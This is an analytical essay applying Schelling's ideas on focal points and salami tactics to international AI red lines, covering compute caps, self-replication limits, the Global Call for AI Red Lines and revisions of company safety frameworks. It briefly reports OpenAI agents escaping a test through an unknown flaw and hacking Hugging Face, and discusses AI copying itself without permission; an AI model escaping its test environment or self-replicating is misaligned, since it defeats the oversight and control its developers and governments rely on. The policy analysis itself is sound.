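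The same paper describes a danger much like the one Schelling studied. Reliable inspections could reduce the pressure early in a race, because a leader who knows that its rival is far behind can take its time. But a trailing state that sees the leader about to finish might immediately deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. It could do this only if the race were close enough for it to have a system worth deploying.

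### Whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage

These fears depend largely on the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman named two conditions for it. AI would have to increase military power so quickly that rivals could not keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

Known leads in AI are short. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, has also measured it in months. Such estimates may miss unreleased models, and a lead in AI models is not the same as a military lead. Still, they suggest that whoever first reaches a dangerous level of capability will probably have a rival close behind.

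If an intelligence recursion sped up AI progress tenfold, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, but even that might not be decisive. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union but did not come to dominate it. Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. These take time, which a rival could use to catch up or find a defence.

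Fearon also doubted that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. The plan would have thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand, so not even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and keep missile submarines in large lakes that enemy navies can't reach. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by far richer countries, and Fearon saw no reason why economic growth from AI would change that.

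Fearon admitted that he had no answer to an AI that could control the minds of military commanders. His argument also assumes that the defender has time to respond, and a sudden advance in AI might leave the defender's weapons exposed for a while. An AI that made a first strike only somewhat more likely to succeed would probably not tempt a government to plan one. It could still make both sides more afraid during a crisis, and Fearon thought war was more likely to start that way than through a planned surprise attack. This is the most direct way AI could bring back Schelling's problem, and it does not require a decisive advantage.

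Conventional forces may be more vulnerable than nuclear ones. Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and AI that found targets faster could increase the advantage of striking first in a war over Taiwan. As in the nuclear case, Fearon's remedy is to make missile launchers harder to find. Better cyberattacks might even make governments more cautious, because a state that wasn't sure its own systems were secure would be less confident that a complicated attack would succeed.

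But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warned that the mere fear that a rival was close to a disarming strike could lead to an attack. Sarah Kreps thought the greatest danger was a long period in which nobody knew how far anyone else had got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thought speed itself was dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. In Schelling's terms, openness helps if it shows that neither side is close to being able to disarm the other. Speed increases the danger if AI improves faster than governments can protect their weapons, because being able to retaliate gives them a reason to wait.

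## Is there a line clear enough for rivals to converge on?

Two rivals who both prefer to hold back still need to know where to stop. In Schelling's account, a line is focal if it is simple, it marks a difference in kind rather than degree, each side can see the other cross it, and both see it as the obvious place to stop.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the best-known campaign for such lines, which began at the United Nations in September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing have also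 signed, as has the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Support in both the United States and China matters because a line isn't focal if only one side recognises it.

The call names no line, and the campaign's website gives ten examples without endorsing any in particular. Some concern what people may do with AI, and others what AI systems may do themselves. The organisers argue that agreement is feasible because even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Schelling also starts from a shared interest, but that interest only gives the couple in the department store a reason to look for each other, and they still have to work out where to meet.

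The organisers see signs of convergence in six workshops they held in five countries, where the same six dangers came up each time:

- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

The participants agreed on subjects, which is much easier than agreeing on limits, and they were attending events run by a campaign that had already published similar examples. A better test would copy Schelling's puzzles by asking American and Chinese officials separately which limit they expect the other side to name, then counting the matches.

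### Whether the examples are lines at all

In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a series of posts by CeSIA's director, a commenter called habryka objected that none of the proposed lines was bright or clear. At the Security Council in September 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had said that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka replied that existing models already give slightly more than zero help with biological weapons. If the line is taken literally, developers had already crossed it when Guterres spoke, and habryka asked whether he therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Some of the campaign's own examples have the same problem. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and fraudsters already use it to impersonate people. A ban would have to make them stop, which Schelling thought was harder than keeping them from starting.

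The director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, answered that the weapons line was Guterres's, not the campaign's. He wrote that putting a specific line in the call would probably have killed the project, and that even the core team was unsure how to word one. He wanted negotiators to settle the wording. He also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum chance of catastrophe, and he thought it mattered little whether that maximum was ten times higher or lower.

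The comparison with aircraft works where one authority sets the rule and enforces it. An airline accepts the regulator's number because the regulator can ground its planes. Two rival states have no such authority above them, and each will press for the number that suits it. Merely proposing an outcome can make it focal, as mentioning a hill did for Schelling's parachutists, but someone has to propose a specific one. By leaving the line open, the organisers attracted more signatures but gave up the chance to make one particular limit obvious.

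Segerie did point to thresholds that companies had already written down. OpenAI had promised that if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from their test through an unknown flaw. Whether that crossed the threshold depends on how many systems count as "many" and how secure a "hardened" system has to be.

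The organisers' research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, takes up this problem. It proposes to find out which AI capabilities rival states themselves fear, and to merge the companies' thresholds into a minimum that every major developer already accepts. It suggests starting with automated AI research, for which two companies had published definitions:

- OpenAI's threshold was a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
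- Anthropic's was two years' worth of progress in one, measured by the growth of effective training compute. The average from 2018 to 2024 was about 35-fold a year, so this meant roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

If both companies measured progress against the same past rate, a developer progressing at three times that rate would have crossed Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's. Both companies are American and worried about the same danger, yet they chose different stopping points.

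### Six candidates

The table applies Schelling's tests to the lines people propose most often. The last column adds the question of whether each line matches the danger. Schelling didn't need to ask this about poison gas, because a line against using gas ruled out the danger itself.

| Candidate | Is there a sharp edge? | Could a rival see a crossing? | Do both sides recognise it? | Does it track the danger? |
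|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Yes, but the number is arbitrary | Partly, from chips and power use | No shared number | Poorly, and less each year |
| AI that copies itself without permission | Fairly sharp for the act, not for the ability | Only if copies spread | Leading scientists do | Well, for loss of control |
| AI research without human help | Only at full automation | Hardly | Some scientists do | Well, if a recursion is possible |
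| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | No | Yes, since 2024 | Only for this one danger |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No, help comes in degrees | In released models, by testing | They ban the weapons, not the help | Well, for this danger |
| A full halt | "None" is sharp, "frontier" is not | Large projects, probably | No | Broadly |

Human control of nuclear launch is the best candidate for such a line. The American and Chinese leaders agreed on it in 2024, and Guterres repeated the demand to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but neither has much reason to cheat, since a machine that launches by mistake endangers its owner as well. It is an open question whether the rule could become a tradition like the non-use of nuclear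 weapons, but either way it would not affect the AI race. The line is also less clear when AI only interprets warnings or recommends targets, because officials with a few minutes to decide may simply follow its advice.

Self-replication may be the line that experts find obvious. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, Hinton and Bengio, recommended several red lines, one of which concerned AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. They agreed after two days of discussion, so this is evidence that experts from both sides can agree on the line, but weaker evidence that each would have guessed it alone.

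*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the campaign, also describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking", because copying is an identifiable action. For harder cases, it suggests drawing one boundary around what is clearly acceptable and another around what clearly isn't, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. But it concedes that developers probably cannot prove that current models will stay behind such a line. Unlike an army, which crosses a river on orders, an AI system might copy itself even though its developer and its government both wanted to keep the agreement. A rival would then have to guess whether the breach was deliberate.

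A full halt is as simple a line as "no gas", and Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* shows that it has organised support. But it would require AI developers to stop something they do every day, while Germany and the Western Allies only had to refrain from using gas. A halt would also preserve the American lead. It could still be a focal point despite that unfairness, but only if China preferred it to no agreement.

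### Why compute is easy to see and easy to outgrow

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity without looking inside the model, so it is the most visible of the candidate lines that would limit the race itself. Governments have set thresholds for it at round numbers, as Schelling's puzzles would lead one to expect. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while President Biden's executive order of 2023 required reports above 10^26. But these thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and no known danger begins at either.

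Wherever rivals set a cap on training compute, it will allow more capable models as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations today and rivals agree on a cap of 10^26. If better methods cut the required compute to a third every year, a developer could build the same capability under the cap after a little more than two years. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies, and a cap on training doesn't limit either.

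Setting the cap very low to allow for this risks banning models that should be allowed. According to the research agenda, OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would in hindsight probably have been a mistake.

### Why the most relevant line is hard to see

For people who fear an intelligence recursion, the share of AI research that AI does by itself is a much more direct measure of the danger. According to a figure Segerie cited, Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026. No step between 26 and 100 per cent stands out as a place to stop. Even 100 per cent is ambiguous, since a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the AI proposes. A rival would see none of this, because the work happens inside the company and may not change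 how many chips it runs.

Rivals therefore have to weigh how much of the danger a line would prevent against how likely both are to keep to it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that both would keep to a compute cap that prevents 40 per cent of the danger, and a 20 per cent chance that both would keep to a limit on automated research that prevents 90 per cent. On average, the cap would prevent 32 per cent of the danger and the research limit 18 per cent. If inspectors could make it more than about 36 per cent likely that both sides would keep to the research limit, that limit would become the better choice.

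The two can also work together. Governments could agree that any developer above a certain amount of compute must admit inspectors to look for automated research or dangerous abilities. The compute threshold would only have to cover most of the projects worth inspecting, which is much easier than separating safe models from dangerous ones. It would still miss a small project that had found a much more efficient method.

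### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement proposed in the Global Call. The organisers' plan had been more modest than their text. They hoped a summit in India would endorse some first red lines in February, and a UN resolution or ministerial statement would open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. In their funding application on Manifund, they aimed for a General Assembly resolution on red lines in September.

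That month, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States or China. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not name any thresholds.

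On 9 November, nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised common evaluation methods and better incident reporting. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. That last promise comes close to one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on AI that nobody can switch off, but nothing in the declaration would oblige a developer to use the switch. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

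Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight. Such a framework need not include any red lines. An AFP report in the Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the request.

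Ministers from several EU countries then called for a global agreement on AI safety, though in remarks to a news outlet and not in a joint proposal. Charter97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report from 1 December, quotes Hungary's technology minister, who wanted the EU to take a common position and initiate the agreement. Poland's representative answered that legislation would not be enough without investment and automatic defences against cyberattacks.

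China and the United States, the two countries whose restraint matters most, have said less. At the Security Council in 2025, according to Segerie, China called for AI to remain under human control, while the United States rejected "centralized global governance". But President Trump offered to pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. That suggests both countries might accept a line about such weapons, although help with weapons is one of the hardest items on the list to separate into what is permitted and what is forbidden.

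### Whether a written agreement still needs a focal point

A written agreement can use a line that nobody would have guessed. If two governments sign a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, each will expect the other to stop there because they both signed it. To that extent, Segerie is right that rivals can create a threshold where none exists. Their negotiators still have to choose one number among many that both would accept, and like Schelling's buyer and seller, they will probably choose a round number or an existing rule. The limits already in American and European law may therefore matter more as existing rules than for any technical merit.

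Even after signing a treaty, rivals may disagree about whether one of them has violated it, because no court can compel a superpower and each government will judge the other's compliance for itself. Suppose the agreed limit is a score of 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and the two sides' measurements of the same model can differ by up to 5 points. A developer may score its own model at 48 while its rival scores it at 53 and concludes that the limit has been broken. Compute is less open to such disputes than tests of ability, which is a reason to put it in a treaty even though it tracks danger poorly.

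The parties also need similar expectations about what follows a violation. David Manheim supports red lines only if they have force behind them, and warns that people will otherwise cross them and redraw them lower down. The research agenda leaves the response open, with possibilities ranging from taxes to the kind of sabotage MAIM's proponents describe. If one government expects a fine for a violation and the other is preparing a cyberattack, they may end up in a conflict neither intended, even though they agreed on the line.

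## Can a limit on AI capability survive small steps?

Even a limit that both sides recognise can fail if a rival uses salami tactics, exceeding it so gradually that no single step seems worth a response. In Schelling's example, a child who has been told to stay out of the water first wets his feet. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Next he wades a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps coming back, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

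Most commitments have a level below which nobody will enforce them. As Schelling pointed out, a country won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, and it usually can't say exactly what would provoke one. A rival can probe for that level by stopping a convoy or flying over the border. If it meets resistance, it says that somebody made a mistake. Otherwise, it does the same again, and the intrusion becomes customary.

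### Why a defender lets it happen

Suppose a rival can take eight small steps past a limit. The defender loses 3 units from each step and would lose 10 by enforcing the limit. It won't give up 10 to avoid losing 3, so it lets the first step pass, and then each later step for the same reason. After eight steps it has lost 24, more than twice what it would have lost by enforcing the limit.

A defender who foresaw this would do better to respond at once, if the response ended the encroachment for good. The defender could wait until the fifth step, when responding would still save 12. From the sixth step on, responding would save at most 9, so the defender would do better to accept the remaining steps.

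At the first step, however, the defender doesn't know where the rival will stop. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will take all eight steps, and assume that otherwise it will stop after one. Responding saves 3 + 21*p* on average, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above one third. If the response has only an even chance of working, the defender has to be about 81 per cent sure that the rival will take all eight steps. A rival that plans to take them all therefore has good reason to look as if it will stop after one.

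The rival may also not believe the threat. Suppose a response reverses only the latest step, and the rival can then try the next one. At the eighth step, the defender would lose 10 by responding and save only 3, so both sides know it won't respond. A response at the seventh step cannot prevent the eighth, so it would also save only 3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the defender never responds, even though it would gladly have committed at the start to responding if that had kept the rival behind the line. Real rivals know less about each other than this, and one that suspects the defender would respond even at a loss will be more careful.

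### The record of small seizures

*Salami Tactics*, by the political scientist Richard Maass (2021), analyses the tactic as a series of limited faits accomplis, which are changes that one state makes without its rival's consent. The rival must then accept each change or escalate to try to undo it, and if it escalates, it will look like the one who started the fight. In Maass's model, the rival gives in when its losses from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it could expect to save.

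One of Maass's cases is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President Madison's agents encouraged a local rebellion, which he used as a pretext to annex the area around Baton Rouge in 1810. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson seized most of the remaining Spanish forts, and the government said he had exceeded his orders but used his gains in negotiations. Spain's empire was collapsing, so it could not risk a war over any of these losses, and in 1819 it agreed to give up all of Florida. Maass chose his cases because they fitted the model closely, so they show how the tactic works but not how often it succeeds.

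Dan Altman, another political scientist, collected broader data for his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. Most of the world's territory is not disputed in this way, so the figure suggests that vague limits invite encroachment. But the other third of land grabs had no such ambiguity to exploit, so a clear border is not enough by itself to prevent one.

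Dan Altman has since studied 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's notice of his book *Taking Territory* (*Dan Altman*, 2026). Large conquests became rarer after 1945, but small seizures continued, and some started wars because the seizing state misjudged its opponent. Schelling had noticed the same danger in Cuba, where the Soviet Union kept adding to its military presence until the United States would tolerate no more.

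Altman thinks states in a crisis often work around each other's red lines instead of trying to scare each other into backing down. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that this theory assumes both sides want to avoid open force, whereas India and Pakistan have used force when they saw an opportunity. The theory therefore applies best where both sides are anxious not to fight, as the United States and China probably would be over a data centre.

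### Approaching MAIM's threshold by degrees

Nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to AI than land is. A government that wants to stop a rival from getting the bomb can forbid it to enrich uranium, to build a weapon or to test one. Altman and Miller studied the weak points in each of these bans that a state can exploit while limiting its punishment. A ban on testing, for example, leaves a state free to build an untested weapon. A ban on AI research done without human help would similarly leave a state free to automate nearly all of the work.

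Maass identified five conditions that make small steps attractive. All five could hold for a state whose AI projects are approaching the level at which MAIM's supporters would want rivals to attack.

| What makes small steps attractive | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| Retaliation is costly | Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could lead to war |
| The defender cannot easily reverse a step | Researchers keep what they have learned and can restart from a saved model |
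| Each step is cheap | Better models earn money |
| The state can calm fears about what comes next | Each step has an ordinary commercial purpose |
| Further gains are possible | Each model can help to build the next |

The leading state may cross a rival's limit in small steps without intending to. Its companies may improve their models only to win customers, while its government pays little attention to how close they are to the limit. A threat can't change a decision to cross the limit if nobody has made one. The threatening state will probably have companies doing the same thing, so it will also hesitate to treat ordinary progress as aggression.

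The eight steps in the earlier territory example did equal harm, but most of the danger from AI may lie in the last step, which could help the defender. A defender that let seven harmless steps pass could still credibly threaten to stop the eighth, provided it could recognise that step and attacking would still do it less harm than the step itself. Suppose the eighth step would do the defender 40 units of harm. Attacking would do it 10 units at the first step and 5 more at each later one, because the rival is using its AI to strengthen its defences. At the eighth step, an attack would do the defender 45 units of harm, more than it would prevent. The defender therefore gains by attacking only up to the sixth step, before its rival has done any harm.

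MAIM's escalation ladder is a partial answer, because it includes responses small enough to match small steps. If a covert cyberattack harms the attacker by 2 and cancels a step worth 3, responding is worthwhile every time. Maass likewise recommends less burdensome and more varied forms of retaliation, including economic ones. Schelling described a successful example from June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped new supplies to the French army until it withdrew, and it did, because it depended on those supplies completely. A state that sells AI chips to a rival could pressure it in the same way. But it can't threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell, and the rival may learn to make its own.

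### How companies have revised their own limits

Companies set limits for themselves in published safety frameworks, which they can revise whenever they like. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind. The company has revised the policy eight times since then. The table lists the main changes, as recorded in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the reasons the company gave for loosening its rules.

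| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it added | Its reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; tests can be six months apart, up from three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The ability seemed less dangerous at the level first chosen; frequent deadlines made for worse tests |
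| March 2025 | It need not define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Its main security standard excludes more kinds of insider | – | The dangers at that level depend little on employees stealing a model |
| February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
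| July 2026 | AI can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | Public notice of what it removes from risk reports | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

The February 2026 version still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. This second promise no longer applies if even one of those competitors lacks strong safeguards, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If there are five such competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance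 of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is only about 33 per cent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower, and to keep developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, the company reduced its levels to "high" and "critical" and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it would handle persuasion through other rules. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

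The two clauses work differently when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stayed in force unless it found that a rival had lapsed, while Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack such evidence and have to use its judgement.

### New evidence or erosion

Companies should revise limits that turn out to be wrong. A limit written in 2023 for AI that did not yet exist was unlikely to be right in every detail. A revision looks more like a response to evidence if the company can say what it has learned about the danger and would have made the same change even if no model had been close to the limit.

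Anthropic's reasons for its 2024 and 2025 changes are mostly of this kind, but some of the changes were also convenient. The company lengthened the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late. It narrowed its security standard eight days before it first released a model under that standard. Outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of why the changes were safe, though neither fact shows that the company was wrong.

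When Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, not a smaller danger, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone may achieve little is serious, but the company had rivals in 2023 too, so the problem was not new. The change was too large and too public to count as salami tactics. Critics noticed it immediately but had no way to make the company keep its promise.

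The threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell when a company has crossed a line. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It then revised the definition in April and July. The current test is whether AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic announced in a share-offering document on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

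This announcement is evidence against the simplest story of erosion, in which a company keeps moving a limit to avoid admitting that it has crossed it. But a company can also weaken a limit without moving it, by committing to do less when it gets there, and Anthropic has done this. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The current policy calls for stronger security, closer monitoring and published reports, and requires a delay only in the situations that depend on competitors.

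### What could make a limit last

A discrete line helps because it leaves fewer small steps to argue about. AI capability grows continuously, so such a line may have to limit what developers do instead of what their models can do. Anthropic's rules on risk reports may be an example, since they always cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A company could still argue about what counts as large-scale, but somebody has to decide to start such a project.

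With an automatic response, the defender would not have to decide at each step whether to act. Slides on deterring faits accomplis (NSI, 2018) describe tripwires as often the best tool, but warn that a clear declaration is not enough and that placing a tripwire can itself provoke the other side. False alarms are another danger when the response is severe. If each of eight harmless steps has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a response by mistake, there is about a 34 per cent chance of at least one mistake. A company can also repeal an automatic rule it wrote for itself, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it turned its threshold for self-copying AI into a prompt for further tests.

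Schelling suggested that a country that can't enforce every detail of a commitment might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If the rival gains 3 from each step but loses 27 when the defender responds, it does better to stop if it expects a response more than one time in ten. By responding that often, the defender would lose an average of only about 1 per step, less than the 3 it loses by doing nothing. Responding occasionally might suit a regulator that inspects companies at random and can fine them, but it would be reckless for a government whose response was a missile strike.

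A safety margin places the limit well below the dangerous level, which leaves time to respond after a company crosses it. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The company removed the margin in 2024, saying that it could not predict capabilities well enough to set a precise one. At the average growth of about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, a sixfold margin would last about six months, and at double that pace, about three. A margin also makes the first steps past the limit harmless, so a company would have a good argument for taking them, and regulators would have to enforce the limit when doing so seemed least necessary.

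An outside judge can reduce the doubt about whether a company has crossed a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. In the earlier example, a judge who raised the defender's estimate of *p* from 30 to 40 per cent would make a response worthwhile, provided the defender had a response available.

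## Can a taboo on dangerous AI form as the nuclear taboo did?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although no authority could enforce that limit. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to think he was exaggerating. Scholars disagree about why governments held back, and whether their restraint offers any hope for AI depends on the reason.

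### A convention that gained weight with age

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) explained the non-use of nuclear weapons as a convention. In his view, these weapons are different largely because people see them as different. By about 1960, American engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the stigma should not apply to these smaller weapons. It still did, partly because no limit on size would have been as clear as a rule against using any nuclear weapons, which had also been true in the Korean War.

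The Eisenhower administration tried to get rid of the convention. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, urged colleagues to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. Two years later, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. But in 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used an atomic weapon for "19 peril-filled years", and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling took this to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment, because each year they resisted temptation made the record more valuable and gave them more to lose by breaking it.

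Suppose a government would gain 10 by using a nuclear weapon in some war, while the tradition of non-use is worth 50 to it if other countries keep to it. The government does better to refrain if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that they will. It might well have doubted that the chance was that high in 1950, after five years of non-use, but would have had much less reason to doubt it after sixty years.

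A government can also keep to the convention without admitting that it exists. In the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs there. Schelling counted this as arms control. The Soviet Union later lost a war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and he had never heard anyone even discuss whether it might use them.

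Schelling thought the tradition of not using nuclear weapons could be broken. If Truman had used them in Korea, the horror might have strengthened the stigma, or the weapons might have come to seem useful. To protect a rule like this, its supporters may have to reject even harmless exceptions. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny nuclear bombs underground, and American arms-control experts dismissed the idea without argument. A rival using salami tactics needs a small first step that others will tolerate, and the experts did not want to provide one.

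### A taboo that the United States resisted

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) accepted that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons may be a focal point, but argued that somebody had to create it. Few Americans saw such a line in 1945. About 86 per cent of those surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the air force planned to treat atomic bombs as a more powerful way to bomb cities. But the bomb could also be compared to poison gas, and some American officials worried enough about that comparison to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

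Tannenwald defines the taboo as the shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, which is distinct from the fact that nobody does it. She traces much of it to people and countries that had no nuclear weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission placed atomic weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", along with chemical and biological ones. The communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition to ban the bomb in 1950 and collected 500 million signatures. The Soviet government backed such campaigns partly to discredit American weapons while it built its own. The United States consistently opposed a ban on use because it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

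Tannenwald agrees with Schelling that non-use, whatever its original cause, can turn into a habit and then an obligation. They differ over what restrains a leader. For Schelling, it can be enough that a leader values the record of non-use and expects others to keep to it. In Tannenwald's account, leaders come to believe that using the weapons would be wrong, or fear a public that believes this.

The taboo began to form in the 1950s, before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate. This timing supports Tannenwald against the view that fear of retaliation created it. It is harder to show that morality decided any particular case. Schelling thought the United States might have had more than enough other reasons not to use the bomb early in the Korean War, and he did not recall anyone worrying much about the precedent.

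### What people say they would do

If the public regards nuclear weapons as taboo, people should refuse to use them even to save their own soldiers. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested this by surveying a representative sample of Americans. Respondents imagined a ground war against Iran. The United States could continue the war and lose an estimated 20,000 soldiers, or launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians.

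Sagan and Valentino reported in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 per cent of one group preferred the nuclear strike, while 67 per cent of a separate group preferred a conventional strike with the same death toll. The 11-point difference suggests that some people object specifically to nuclear weapons, but most did not object strongly enough to give up the strike.

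Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid losing 20,000 soldiers. But respondents could approve of a president's decision without preferring it, and War on the Rocks noted that they saw the strike that killed 2 million as worse than the ground war.

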